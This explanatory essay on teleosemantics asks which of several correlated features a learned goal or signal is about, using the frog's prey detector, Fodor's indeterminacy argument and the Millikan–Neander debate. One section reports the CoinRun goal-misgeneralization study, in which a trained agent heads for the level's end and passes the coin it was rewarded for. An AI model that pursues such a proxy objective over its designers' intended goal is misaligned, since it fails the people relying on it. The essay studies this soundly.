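# Which of several correlated features is a learned goal about?

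## What is the puzzle about the frog and the coin?

The content of a mental state is what the state is about. For a report, this is the condition that makes it correct, and for a goal, the condition that satisfies it. In teleosemantics, a family of theories in the philosophy of mind, content depends on history, specifically on what natural selection or a similar process favoured a state (or the system behind it) for doing. The standard example is a frog that snaps at small dark moving things, which in its habitat are mostly flies. In a similar, more recent case from machine learning, an AI agent learned to play a simple video game on levels where the coin always lay at the far end, so heading for the coin also meant heading for the end. In both cases, selection favoured a response to features that occurred together. The puzzle is whether that history can determine which of those features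 the frog's signal, or the agent's goal, is about.

### What sets off the snap

The frog example in philosophy comes from neurophysiology. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded from single fibres in the optic nerve of *Rana pipiens*, and from their endings in the tectum, the frog's main visual centre. They placed a motionless frog in front of an aluminium hemisphere and used a magnet on the outside to drag small objects across the inside. Earlier work had relied on spots of light, but Lettvin and colleagues wanted to try things a frog might eat or flee from, as well as geometrical figures.

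Lettvin and colleagues found four main groups of fibres, each responsive to a different feature: a sharp contrast, a small convex boundary, a moving edge, and a general dimming. The convexity group comes closest to the philosophers' example. These fibres fire when a dark object about three degrees across or smaller enters their patch of the visual field (the full moon covers about half a degree), and they fire more if the object moves in jerks. They do not respond to the straight edge of a large dark square, but they respond well when the same square enters corner first. Objects lighter than their background have almost no effect. In one demonstration, the experimenters waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the frog and got no response. They got an excellent response when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but none when they fixed the object to the photograph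 and moved the two together. They admit that they were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

None of this measures the snap itself, since the frogs were lying still on a cork platform. But Lettvin and colleagues also describe how frogs feed on land. A frog chooses its food only by size and movement. It will leap at a dangled bit of meat, or at any small object that moves like an insect or a worm, but it will starve surrounded by food that doesn't move.

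Later research described the trigger more precisely than "small, dark and moving", but it still depends on how a thing looks and moves, not on whether it is food. According to the review *Evolutionary aspects of self- and world consciousness in vertebrates*, frogs have at least two visual pathways, and David Ingle's work linked one of them, through the tectum, to catching prey and escaping from looming objects, and the other to steering around barriers. The same review credits Jörg-Peter Ewert with showing that frogs and toads treat a small horizontal stripe as prey and a vertical stripe as a possible predator. *Neurocircuitry of Predatory Hunting* reports that in toads, a bar moving parallel to the animal's body is enough to set off an attack.

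### From function to content

Suppose that an inner state of the frog links seeing something to snapping at it. Philosophers usually just posit such a state, and it need not be the activity of any one fibre that Lettvin and colleagues recorded. Bergman calls this state R and lists three plausible candidates for what it is about: a fly, food, or merely a small dark moving thing. He does not list BB gun pellets, though a stray pellet might set off R quite reliably.

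Explaining why R is not also about pellets takes some work. On the crudest theory of content, a state is about whatever causes it. The first pellet to cause R would then become part of what R is about, and the frog could never be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a person who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and sees it as a cat. We want to call this misrepresentation, which means that a state occurs when its content does not hold, but on the crude theory the person's CAT state is about both cats and crumpled paper. Many philosophers think that a state that cannot misrepresent does not represent at all.

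Teleosemantics uses the notion of function to account for error. An item's etiological function is the effect for which selection favoured past items of its type, so that effect helps explain why the present ones exist. Pumping blood is the heart's function because it helped past animals leave descendants, which also have hearts. An item keeps its function even when it cannot perform it. A damaged pineal gland that secretes no melatonin still has the function of secreting melatonin, which is why we call the gland damaged. Saying that an item is "supposed" to do something in this sense is a claim about its ancestry, not a moral claim.

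Bergman turns this into a rule that he calls basic teleosemantics. An item is subject to a teleological norm to have some property if its ancestors' having that property helps explain why the lineage lasted and spread. A representation R then has the content *p* if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. R is subject to a teleological norm on which R should occur only if *p*.
2. That norm sets a different condition for each member of R's family, meaning the contrasting signals that the same mechanism can produce.

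The second condition excludes background circumstances. Frogs need oxygen whichever signal is firing, so no signal is about oxygen. But the frog's signals differ in where they direct the tongue, and R directs it to a particular location, say *x*.

"There is a fly at *x*" passes the rule, because when ancestral signals of R's type occurred with a fly at *x*, the frog caught it and ate, and this helps explain why there are frogs with such signals. "There is a small dark moving thing at *x*" also passes, because those ancestors caught flies by responding to small dark moving things. So does "there is food at *x*", because the flies did the frogs good only by being food. The rule excludes pellets, because even if ancestral frogs sometimes snapped at such things, doing so never helped the lineage. That leaves three contents. Philosophers call this indeterminacy, meaning that the facts to which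 a theory appeals fit several contents equally well and don't single one out.

It might seem that nothing hangs on the choice, given that the tongue shoots out in the same way whatever R is about. What hangs on it is whether the frog has made a mistake:

| The frog snaps at | R is about small dark moving things | R is about flies | R is about food |
|---|---|---|---|
| a live fly | correct | correct | correct |
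| a bit of dangled meat | correct | error | correct |
| a BB pellet | correct | error | error |

A pellet satisfies one of the candidate contents, though it is not itself a candidate. If R is about small dark moving things, a frog with a stomach full of pellets has seen everything correctly but been unlucky in its surroundings. Errors are then rare but still possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions frogs with brain damage that try to catch the experimenter's hand. If R is about food, healthy frogs make a mistake whenever something inedible of the right size goes by. Ruth Millikan has defended food as the answer, and Karen Neander has defended the visible features. Neander calls content "low" when it is close to the features that the animal detects and "high" when it is close to the benefit.

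### A coin at the end of every level

The agent in the second case learned by reinforcement learning. Its designers specify a reward, a number that the environment returns as the agent acts. Training then adjusts the agent's policy, the mapping from its observations to its actions, to increase the reward. In a video game, an observation might be the pixels on the screen, and an action might be a jump to the right. The training distribution is the range of situations that training draws from, along with how often each occurs. If an agent trains only on daytime driving, its training distribution contains no night roads.

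*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced the game, CoinRun. The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of a level. A single coin lies at the far right, and between them are fixed and moving obstacles that kill the character on contact. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin. A level ends when the character dies, when it gets the coin, or after 1,000 time steps.

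CoinRun was meant to test whether agents learn skills or merely memorise levels. A program generates each level from a numerical seed, so the supply is practically endless. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on new ones. They also trained an agent with a new random seed each time, and it played roughly two million distinct levels. The levels varied widely in terrain, obstacles and difficulty, but the coin was on the far right in every one.

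Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a version in which the coin gave a reward of 10 and, during training, always lay against a wall at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the trained agent often ran straight past it to the end.

The paper *CoinRun* (2023) describes the set-up mathematically. Let *E* be the set of levels with the coin at the right-hand end. Let *R* (now a reward function, not the frog's state) give reward for getting the coin, and let *R′* give reward when the agent first reaches the right-hand end of the level. The two functions are equal on *E*, so a policy that is optimal for *R* on *E* is also optimal for *R′*, and further training on *E* cannot favour either function through the reward. Outside *E* the two functions can disagree completely.

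A theory built for frogs may also apply to trained systems, since many teleosemanticists allow functions that come from learning as well as from evolution. Nicholas Shea's 2018 account recognises three processes that can fix what counts as success: natural selection, contribution to a system's own persistence, and learning from feedback. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) applies this account with machine training as the relevant history. On this view, an outcome is a success if outcomes of that kind helped in the past to create or reinforce the disposition to produce that very behaviour. This fits the coin agent well enough to raise the question of what its goal is about. But "got the coin" and "got to the end" both describe every outcome that reinforced its running to the right, so the theory faces the same problem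 here as it does with the frog.

The frog's state is mainly a report, which can be correct or incorrect, whereas a goal directs behaviour and is satisfied or frustrated. Peter Schulte and Karen Neander, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, remark that work on belief-like states has dominated the field, with less on desire-like ones. The two kinds of state can overlap, since the frog's signal also launches the tongue, and Millikan allows for states that report and direct at once. Still, the difference makes the agent's behaviour harder to interpret. An agent that runs past a coin might have the right-hand end as its goal, or it might have the coin as its goal and fail to register the coin anywhere but in its usual place. Its behaviour depends on both its goal and what it takes its situation to be, so a mistake about the situation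 can look like a different goal.

### History, behaviour and content

Discussions of both cases tend to conflate three questions. The historical question is what selection favoured this system for doing. The behavioural question is what the system would do if the features did not occur together. The question about content is what the system's state is about.

Two people can agree on everything a frog does and still disagree about the content of R. People have dangled things in front of frogs, so we know roughly what a frog does when a moving thing isn't food or when food doesn't move. Someone who thinks R is about food and someone who thinks it is about small dark moving things can both accept all these observations, but only the first will count the snaps at pellets as errors. The same caution applies to what Langosco and colleagues call the agent's behavioural objective, the reward that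 it appears to optimise. This primarily describes conduct, and they note that more than one objective may fit the same conduct. For example, an agent that moves right could be heading for a tall wall.

History does not settle behaviour either. Training rewarded the CoinRun agent only for coins, yet it often leaves them behind. Nobody recorded which of the frog's ancestors' snaps led to a meal, but in CoinRun the seed fixes the level, so a researcher could in principle reconstruct every rewarded moment of training. Each would involve both a coin and the right-hand end of a level, so even a complete history would not separate the two.

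### Three sources of indeterminacy

"Selection leaves content indeterminate" can itself mean several things, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three problems that go under the name.

One puzzle is about features that always occur together. Jerry Fodor argued that if it benefits a frog to snap when there is a fly, and flies reliably coincide with small dark moving things, then it benefits the frog equally to snap when there is a small dark moving thing. We can describe the function either way, and nothing in nature makes one description more correct than the other. Perfect coincidence is a simplifying assumption for real frogs, since ponds also contain drifting specks of mud, but it holds in CoinRun's training levels.

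A separate problem arises when the features are successive steps towards one benefit, and it would remain even if they often occurred separately. Neander's example is a gene in an antelope. The gene alters the shape of the animal's haemoglobin, which raises its oxygen uptake. This lets the antelope climb to higher ground, where the summer pasture is richer, so it is better nourished and more likely to survive and breed. Selection favoured the gene for all of these effects. Each of them contributed to the benefit, so looking for the one that caused it doesn't help. The frog's detector worked through similar steps. It responded to small dark moving things, which let the frog catch them and get fed. In the same way, the agent reached the coin by running to the right. The coin and the end of the level present both problems, because they always coincided and were also two stages of a single route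 to the reward.

The remaining problem is to say which link in a causal chain a representation is about. A fly reflects light, the light forms a pattern on the retina, and the retina excites the tectum. Ancestral frogs could respond to flies only by responding to the light and the retinal pattern, so any selection for responding to one was selection for responding to the others. Yet hardly anyone wants to say that R is about the frog's own retina. Philosophers call the near links proximal and the far ones distal, and the difficulty is to explain why content should be distal. The same problem arises for the agent, because its policy receives only pixels that depict the coin, and training responds to the reward signal that follows. Even a theory that settled whether the goal is about the coin or the right-hand end could leave open whether it is about the coin, the pixels or the reward.

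## Can selection tell apart features that always occur together?

Fodor's argument about the frog, which he published in 1990, implies that it cannot, and that teleosemantics fails as a result. In the general form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, the argument concerns any two features, F and G, that reliably coincided where an animal's ancestors lived:

1. Responding in a certain way when F was present helped the ancestors to survive and breed.
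2. Whenever F was present, so was G, and the other way round.
3. So responding in that way when G was present helped them exactly as much.
4. The history of selection therefore fits "this mechanism has the function of detecting F" and "this mechanism has the function of detecting G" equally well.
5. If content depends on function, the history leaves open whether the mechanism's signal is about F or about G.

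Teleosemanticists set out to explain content by facts that don't presuppose it, so they can't settle what the frog's signal is about by picking a description, even though most people would call the frog's mechanism a fly detector. If they did, the signal's content would depend on how somebody chose to describe the frog, and choosing a description takes a mind whose states already have content.

### One set of meals, two descriptions

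The argument depends mostly on step 3. Fodor writes in *Against Darwinism* (2008) that a frog that snaps at black dots gets as many flies, "snap for snap", as a frog that snaps at flies.

Martínez, in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, supplies the arithmetic for an imaginary creature called Democritus. A mechanism in Democritus's brain switches on whenever something orange and round is nearby, and he then grabs the thing and eats it. Most orange round things where he lives are peaches, which are good for him. To score the mechanism as a detector of some feature F, Martínez sorts every occasion into a hit (on, with F present), a miss (off, with F present), a false alarm (on, with F absent) or a correct rejection (off, with F absent). Each outcome has a probability *P* and a value *w* for the creature's fitness, which here means its number of offspring. The mechanism's fitness contribution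 as an F-detector, *FC*(F), is the weighted average:

*FC*(F) = *P*(F) × [*P*(on | F) *w*(on | F) + *P*(off | F) *w*(off | F)] + *P*(not F) × [*P*(on | not F) *w*(on | not F) + *P*(off | not F) *w*(off | not F)]

Suppose Democritus comes across 100 orange round things, 90 of which are peaches. Eating a peach is worth 1, eating one of the other ten is worth −1, and leaving the mechanism off is worth 0. If the mechanism is a peach detector, it has 90 hits worth 1 each and 10 false alarms worth −1 each, for a total of 80. If it is a detector of orange round things, it has 100 hits worth 0.8 on average, which also total 80. Martínez derives the equality in general. The totals must be equal because both add up the values of the same meals.

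In this example the features don't even coincide perfectly, since one orange round thing in ten is not a peach. So a theory based only on how much good a response did will face Fodor's problem in ordinary habitats too.

### Selection for and selection of

The sum leaves out why the meals did Democritus any good, and the standard reply to Fodor starts there. It uses a distinction that the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober drew in 1984 and that Kim Sterelny (1990) and Ruth Millikan (1991) applied to mental content.

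Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, defines selection *of* a trait and selection *for* a trait. There is selection of a trait if the individuals that have it are fitter, on average, than those that lack it. There is selection for a trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. Hearts, for example, pump blood and make a thumping noise. In a population where only some animals have hearts, the same animals have both traits, so the two traits have the same average fitness. If hearts spread, there was selection of both traits but selection for pumping only, because the pumping kept the animals alive and the noise did nothing for them.

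Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, returns to a toy he had first used to explain the distinction. It contains large red balls, medium-sized yellow balls and small green balls, with perforated disks between the levels and smaller holes in the lower disks. When you shake it upright, the red balls stay at the top, the yellow ones settle in the middle and the green ones drop to the bottom. Being small and being green therefore predict equally well which balls reach the bottom. But the holes let a ball through because of its size, so the toy selects for being small, and the balls that reach the bottom are green only because the small balls happen to be green.

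This leaves step 3 of Fodor's argument intact as a claim about how successful the response was, but step 4 doesn't follow from it. F and G can have the same record of success even though only F caused it, and on the etiological account a function is what past items were selected *for*.

Fodor thinks that this answer is circular. If all the flies in a pond are black nuisances, then a frog that catches a fly catches a black nuisance, and we can swap one description for the other without making a true statement false. We can't do that with beliefs, since someone can believe that Venus is the Morning Star without believing that it is the Evening Star. Philosophers call contexts where such a swap can make a true statement false intensional (with an *s*). "Selected for" is also intensional, since a mechanism selected for catching flies need not be one selected for catching black nuisances. Fodor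 concludes that anyone who explains the content of thoughts by what mechanisms were selected for has only explained one intensional notion by another.

But Sober points out that a causal claim can also go from true to false when one term is swapped for another that picks out the same things. The small balls in the toy are the green balls, yet "the ball fell because it was small" is true and "the ball fell because it was green" is false. No mind is involved in this. If "selected for" is sensitive to such swaps only because "caused" is, then a teleosemanticist can use it without assuming any mental content. In *Darwin and Disjunction* (1992), Shapiro draws a similar conclusion from biology. He argues that a representational state counts as the solution to a problem set by selection only under particular descriptions, and that branches of evolutionary theory such as the study of foraging could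 not generalise otherwise.

### Varying one feature at a time

The causal reading implies a test for two features that always occurred together. We change one while holding the other fixed, ask whether success would have changed, and then repeat the test with the features swapped. For the heart, Sober suggests asking how well animals would do if their hearts thumped but didn't pump, and how well they would do if their hearts pumped silently. For the toy, we can add a small red ball, which will fall to the bottom, and a large green one, which won't.

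Geneticists do something similar with gene knockouts. When two genes always occur together in a wild population, they can disable one in the laboratory, then only the other, then both, and compare how the animals fare. In ebony fruit flies, a dark colour comes with a disordered rhythm of movement. Rafael Ventura suggests that in dark surroundings these flies would still do well if their rhythm were normal, while pale flies would presumably not do well just by acquiring the disorder, so the ebony flies' success there depends on their colour.

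Fodor himself gives a good example in a letter that the writer Steven Poole quotes on his blog. In the Arctic, every white polar bear also matches its background. To find out whether polar bears were selected for being white or for matching, we can ask what would have happened if the background had been orange. A white bear would then have been easy to see, so if the benefit of the coat was camouflage, the bears were selected for matching their background.

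The test can also rule out some features in the frog's case. Suppose that every fly in a certain pond hatched on the east bank. "Fly" and "thing hatched on the east bank" would then describe exactly the same things in the local frogs' history. But a fly from the west bank would have fed a frog just as well, and an inedible object from the east bank would not have fed it. So the content of the signal does not include the east bank.

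This test depends on what would have happened, and nobody can rerun the evolution of frogs to find out. Experiments on living animals provide evidence about their ancestors, but it will sometimes be poor. That limits what we can know about past causes without making the facts about them any less definite. The test can also go wrong when either of two features would have been enough alone, because removing one then makes no difference even if it was the actual cause. Sober acknowledges that such cases are a problem for any view that simply equates causes with what would have happened otherwise. The test therefore has to be stated more carefully, but these cases give no reason to think that pumping and thumping are equally good candidates for the cause.

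### Hearts and kidneys, angles and sides

Fodor then looked for features that no experiment could separate. Every creature with a heart also has a kidney, and he assumed that this holds by natural law. Every closed, straight-sided figure with three angles has three sides, and that holds by logic. Yet we can think about hearts without thinking about kidneys, and about angles without thinking about sides. According to Fodor, selection histories are too coarse to explain the difference between these thoughts.

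According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the answer depends on whether the two features have the same causal powers, or roughly the same capacity to make things happen. Hearts and kidneys don't. If a predator finds its prey by sensing heartbeats, everything it catches may also have kidneys, but the kidneys never set off the mechanism. Even though the two organs always occur together, selection can only have favoured a sensitivity that the predator's ancestors had, and they had none to kidneys.

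If two features have exactly the same causal powers, then on some theories of properties they are one property with two names, and selection has nothing to tell apart. Thinking of a figure as three-angled could still differ from thinking of it as three-sided, but the difference would lie in the thinker. The two thoughts might play different parts in reasoning, or one might be built from the concept of an angle and the other from the concept of a side. Teleosemantic theories mostly try to explain what a state refers to, so their proponents can leave such differences to another theory.

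Angles and sides may not belong in this group. One machine could recognise triangles by counting corners and another by counting edges, and a smudge over one corner might cause only the first to fail. If that is enough to give the features different causal powers, we can treat them like the heart and the kidney. Either way the teleosemanticist has an answer, but varying one feature at a time can't help find it, because a closed straight-sided figure can't have three angles and four sides. Finding it requires examining how the mechanism works or settling the metaphysical question of what makes two properties the same, which frog biology can't resolve.

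### The dispute over *What Darwin Got Wrong*

In their 2010 book *What Darwin Got Wrong*, Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini turned the frog argument against evolutionary theory itself. Sober reconstructs their main argument like this:

1. If there was selection for one trait and not for another that always accompanied it, then certain claims must be true about what would have happened had the two come apart.
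2. Such claims can be true only if natural selection is an agent with intentions, or if there are laws about selection for traits.
3. Natural selection has no mind.
4. There are no laws about selection for traits.
5. So there is never selection for only one of two traits that always occur together.

The idea that intentions could determine which feature is selected for comes from breeding. In *Against Darwinism*, Fodor imagines a grandmother who grows zinnias for market. The zinnias that sell best also have elaborate roots, but she selects for the price and not the roots, because she has the price in mind. "Mother Nature" could select for one feature in the same way if she existed.

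The comparison seems to prove less than Fodor wants. Granny's interest in money matters because it causes her to keep some plants and discard others. If a plant with poor roots had fetched a good price, she would have kept it. Cold weather and hungry birds also cause some organisms to leave more descendants than others, and we can ask how they would have affected a different organism without supposing that they intended anything.

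Sober rejects the claim that there are no laws. He points to a 1930 model of the sex ratio by the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher. In a population of 60 males and 40 females that produces 120 offspring, each offspring has one father and one mother, so the males average two offspring and the females three. If mating is random and sons take as many resources to raise as daughters, parents who produce daughters will tend to have more grandchildren. Whenever males are in the majority in a population of this kind, selection will favor producing daughters. This holds for populations that never existed as well as those that did, which is all the argument requires of a law. Biologists usually call this a model, and Sober thinks it is a mathematical truth when stated carefully.

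Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini doubt that there could be laws about which traits selection favours, because whether a trait helps depends on so much else. Being large, for example, is good for some creatures and bad for others. Sober replies that there are laws of gravity even though the gravitational force on the earth also depends on a great many bodies. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini object in *What Darwin Got Wrong: Update for the paperback edition* that the law of gravity involves only masses and distances, while a law of fitness would have to account separately for every kind of creature and environment. That is a fair objection to a single law covering all of evolution, but Sober doesn't need one, since models of the sex ratio, altruism and foraging can each state conditions under which selection will favour some trait.

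The book also compares the sorting toy to a sieve, and argues that what a sieve selects for depends on its user. A cook sifting flour wants the small particles, while a prospector panning for gold wants the large ones. Sober agrees that someone has to stipulate whether balls succeed by reaching the bottom or by staying at the top, but says that size makes the difference either way, and colour doesn't. In nature, he adds, no one needs to stipulate this, because success is survival and reproduction. He also points out that the book says the toy's effect on the balls is independent of colour, then says a page later that one might equally well describe the toy as sorting for colour.

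The book's thesis is hard to state. According to Sober, it is that no claim of the form "there was selection for this trait and not for its constant companion" is ever true. The philosophers Ned Block and Philip Kitcher understood it as a denial that there is any fact about which of two linked traits causes reproductive success. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini call that denial preposterous. If scotch on the rocks makes you tipsy, they say, you can find out why by drinking the whisky neat and then drinking iced water, and biologists can do the equivalent. Their complaint is that Darwin's theory needs a mechanism to separate the cause from its companion and doesn't provide one. Scientists can run experiments, they argue, but natural selection can only respond to correlations between traits and fitness, and two traits that always occur together correlate with fitness equally well.

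According to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, Block and Kitcher answer that causation already separates such features. If dark moths survived because they were dark, then selection favoured darkness, and no further mechanism has to pick it out. Sober argues similarly from his definition. "Selection for T" just means that having T causes greater reproductive success, so no mechanism is needed to connect the two. Cognition and Culture's *Block and Kitcher review What Darwin Got Wrong by Fodor and Piatelli-Palmarini* (2010) reproduces a passage in which the reviewers also criticise the book's science, finding "no detailed engagement with the practice of evolutionary biology".

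Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini reply that the definition makes the theory empty. They argue that if "selected for" means "caused reproductive success", then biologists who say that creatures have a trait because it was selected for are saying only that the trait caused reproductive success because it caused reproductive success. But this argument replaces what biologists are trying to explain, which is why creatures have the trait now. With the definition filled in, their explanation becomes "today's animals have hearts because hearts helped their ancestors to survive and breed", which is informative and could have been false.

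Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini concede that there is a fact about which of two linked traits caused past success, and that we can sometimes discover it. For theories of content, this concession is the most important part of the exchange, because an etiological function needs no more than such a fact. Even if their criticism of Darwin's theory were right, a teleosemanticist could appeal directly to the causal facts and say that the frog's signal is not about the east bank.

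### When both features do some of the work

However, two traits that occur together may both contribute to reproductive success. One example, from the New York Review of Books review of the book, is the peppered moth, whose dark and pale forms also differ as caterpillars. If the caterpillar difference helped the moths as well as the adult colour, there was selection for both traits, and it is a mistake to ask which one was "really" selected for.

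*On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* calls the use of Sober's distinction to settle content the Target of Selection Argument. Karen Neander, and separately Richard Goode and Paul Griffiths, noticed in 1995 that this argument cannot decide between the two main candidates for the frog's content, the look of the fly and its food value. A frog shown a pellet that looks just like a fly snaps but gets no food. A frog shown a real fly that is pale and motionless never snaps, so it gets no food either. Changing either feature would have left the frog's ancestors without a meal, so both features mattered to selection, unlike the thump of the heart.

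## Is the frog's signal about the dark speck or about food?

The difficulty Neander raised in 1995 is not limited to frogs. Selection usually favours a trait for a series of effects, as it did with the altered haemoglobin in her antelopes. This creates what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the problem of complex causal roles. On the etiological account, every effect in the series that helped the trait spread is part of its function.

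A biologist can accept a function that has several stages, but it causes more trouble for a theory of content, because different things in the world matter at different stages. For the frog's detector, small dark moving things ("specks" for short) matter at the first stage and food matters near the end, and the history of selection includes every stage.

Bergman, following Neander, explains that the frog tracks specks in order to track flies, and tracks flies in order to track food. The relation runs only one way, since the frog doesn't get food in order to detect specks. We can therefore order the candidates from low content (specks) to high content (food), but this order gives no reason to choose one candidate over another as what the signal is about.

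### What each answer gains

By Martínez's arithmetic, a detector contributes the same total to fitness whether we describe it as detecting specks or food, as with Democritus and his peaches. That total depends on how often the signal is true and how much a true signal is worth, which change in opposite directions as we move along the line. In Bergman's summary, low content maximises the probability that a signal is true, while high content maximises the benefit the frog can expect from a true one.

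Some invented figures illustrate the trade-off. Suppose that R occurs 100 times. A speck is present 98 times, and the detector misfires the other two. In 70 of the 98 cases, the speck is food. A meal adds 10 units of fitness, and a wasted snap subtracts 1. If R is about specks, the true signals lead to 70 meals and 28 wasted snaps, so a true signal adds (70 × 10 − 28 × 1) / 98, or about 6.9 units, on average. If R is about food, every true signal leads to a meal and adds 10 units.

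| Invented figures for 100 signals | R is about specks | R is about food |
|---|---|---|
| True signals | 98 | 70 |
| Average value of a true signal | about 6.9 | 10 |
| False signals | 2 | 30 |
| Average value of a false signal | −1 | −1 |
| Total value | 670 | 670 |

Selection responds to the total, which is 670 in both columns because both describe the same hundred snaps. Someone who thinks a healthy animal's signals should mostly be true will prefer the speck, while someone who thinks a true signal should explain why snapping benefited the frog will prefer food. The figures don't favour either preference, so a theory that chooses between the speck and food needs an additional principle. Millikan's principle concerns the mechanisms that use the signal, and Neander's concerns the mechanisms that produce it.

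### What the prey-catching system depends on

Philosophers call the mechanism that generates a signal its producer and the mechanism that uses it to guide behaviour its consumer. The two can belong to different animals. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail to warn of danger, the beaver is the producer and the neighbours that dive for cover are the consumers. In the frog, the visual system is the producer and the prey-catching system is the consumer.

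According to the 2022 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Millikan's theory derives the signal's content from its consumer in two steps. The first is to identify the consumer's function. Prey-catching systems spread among ancestral frogs because they fed the frogs that had them, so their function is to provide food. The second is to ask how the signal had to correspond to the world on the past occasions when these systems provided food in the usual way. There had to be food where the tongue struck. R therefore has the content "there is food at *x*", and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake.

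For a signal to be about food, Millikan's theory requires only that food was present often enough for prey-catching systems to benefit. In the invented example, R can therefore be about food even though there is no food on 30 of the 100 occasions. Fred Dretske, who pioneered a rival approach based on information, set a stricter condition for a signal to indicate something. In the right conditions, the signal must never occur without the thing it indicates.

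Identifying the consumer of R doesn't by itself settle whether R is about food or specks. One consumer is the motor system that turns the frog towards its target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that we could describe this system's function as turning the frog towards food or towards specks, so the same ambiguity arises for the consumer. Millikan's question about the conditions for success does more to rule out the speck, because frogs have never been fed by catching specks that weren't food.

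### The infertile hoverfly

But success depends on many conditions, and it is hard to count only one of them as what the signal is about. Neander makes this objection using Millikan's own example of the male hoverfly. The male has a detector that fires when a shadow of a certain shape crosses his retina at a certain speed. He then darts off in a direction that depends on the shadow's speed and angle, and often enough this brings him to a female.

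Neander asks what was true on all and only those occasions when a chase led to descendants. The target had to be a fertile female hoverfly that lived long enough to lay eggs, and the eggs had to hatch into fertile offspring. If the content includes all of these conditions, a male who chases a female that is infertile or about to be eaten by a bat is misrepresenting her. The frog's signal has the same problem. A catch can harm the frog if the fly is infected or a crow is nearby, so R would be about uninfected food with no crow nearby, and so on. In terms of the trade-off, each added condition makes true signals rarer and more valuable, and the process ends only at something like "whatever will in fact do the frog good".

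One way to resist is to count fewer conditions. Millikan looks for the least detailed explanation of the consumer's past successes, which can leave out gravity and other constant background conditions. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, applies this to the dragonfly. It has neurons that fire only when a target about one or two degrees across moves in a particular direction through the right part of its visual field. The dragonfly then flies off to intercept the target, and it catches its prey about 95 per cent of the time. A defender of Millikan could say that the explanation needn't mention the absence of poison, because causal explanations don't usually mention the absence of things that would have interfered. Artiga accepts that such rules may exclude some candidates. But if the prey is always a mosquito, then being nutritious, being small enough and being a mosquito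 all helped to cause the success, so the least detailed explanation could reasonably mention any of them.

In work from 2004 and 2009, Millikan replies that a signal can be about a condition only if its producer has the function of making the signal correspond to that condition. She argues that the producer can do this only if it has some sign of the condition. The male hoverfly's visual system gets no sign of whether a female is fertile or about to be eaten, so the signal's content does not include these conditions.

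Martínez argues that the male does get such a sign. On a common view of information, one event carries information about another if it makes the other more probable, and not just by chance. Suppose (the figures are again invented) that 1,000 things fly past the male, including 100 females, of which 90 are fertile. His detector fires at all the females and at 100 of the other things. A passing thing has a 9 per cent probability of being a fertile female, but if it sets off the detector, the probability rises to 45 per cent. The rise is not accidental, because most females are fertile for lasting biological reasons. Martínez even thinks that the signal carries information about females that will survive to breed, because the density of predators also stays roughly constant.

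Millikan had a narrower comparison in mind. The detector fires at fertile and infertile females alike, so a firing doesn't make it more likely that a given female is fertile, but it does make it more likely that a given hoverfly is female. Martínez replies that a firing also makes it more likely that a given hoverfly is a fertile female, and that Millikan has given no reason to ignore this.

Millikan's comparison may also count against her own account of the frog. The frog's detector fires at edible and inedible specks alike, so its firing doesn't make it more likely that a given speck is food. If this kind of insensitivity means that the hoverfly's signal isn't about fertility, it should also mean that the frog's signal isn't about food.

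David Papineau, who also explains content by how signals are used, tries instead to narrow the consumer's function. He introduced the idea for desires. A desire for food leads to movements, then to eating, then to the uptake of nutrients and finally to greater fitness, and he needed a reason to single out eating. He answered that each trait has a specific function, roughly the immediate effect it contributes as one component of a larger system. In 2016 he extended the idea to simpler animals. On Bergman's reading, a consumer's specific function is what it does without the help of other systems. Turning a fly into nourishment also takes a gut, but the prey-catching system catches flying insects by itself, so Papineau concludes that R is about a flying insect.

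Bergman finds it unclear why the specific function should be catching flying insects rather than only those that aren't poisonous, since no other system in the frog makes sure that its prey is safe. It is equally unclear why the function isn't just catching specks, since no other system makes sure that a speck is an insect. The answer also depends on where we draw the boundary around the consumer. If we include the gut, the specific function is closer to catching food. Papineau, in *Is Representation Rife?*, concludes that states simpler than beliefs and desires have content only relative to the biological system we view them as part of.

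### Creatures that like red

In 1992 Paul Pietroski described an imaginary species, the kimu, to raise a different objection to Millikan's theory. The kimu were once colour-blind. Then a mutation gave some of them a mechanism that goes into a state, B, in response to red. These kimu enjoyed being in B, so each morning they climbed the nearest hill to see the rising sun or some red flowers. Predators called snorf hunted in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spread only because the climbers escaped them.

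Pietroski holds that B is about red, and that the kimu like to look at red things. On Millikan's theory, B is about the absence of snorf, because that was the condition that made climbing beneficial, and nothing in the kimu's brain is about red. Yet kimu alive today may never have seen a snorf, and might not recognise one in front of them. Pietroski adds a behavioural test in which we plant a red flag in the middle of a crowd of snorf, and the kimu eagerly join them.

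The flag can't settle the dispute, because Millikan can also predict that the kimu will walk towards it. She would count this as a mistake, as she does when a frog snaps at a pellet. But it would be an odd mistake, because the kimu would be wrong about the presence of animals they can't detect. Their own experience might never correct them, whereas a frog at least ends up either with food in its mouth or without it.

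Millikan accepts what her theory implies about the kimu, whose state she interprets as "fewer snorf this way". She argues that we have to distinguish what a state is about from what causes it. How else, she asks, could a tortoise think "chow this way", when nutritional value is invisible and can't affect its visual system? A tortoise may not have such a thought, but the same question arises for people. We think about water as a substance with a hidden nature, and people thought about it long before anyone knew its chemical composition. A theory on which a state can only be about its causes has to explain how we do this.

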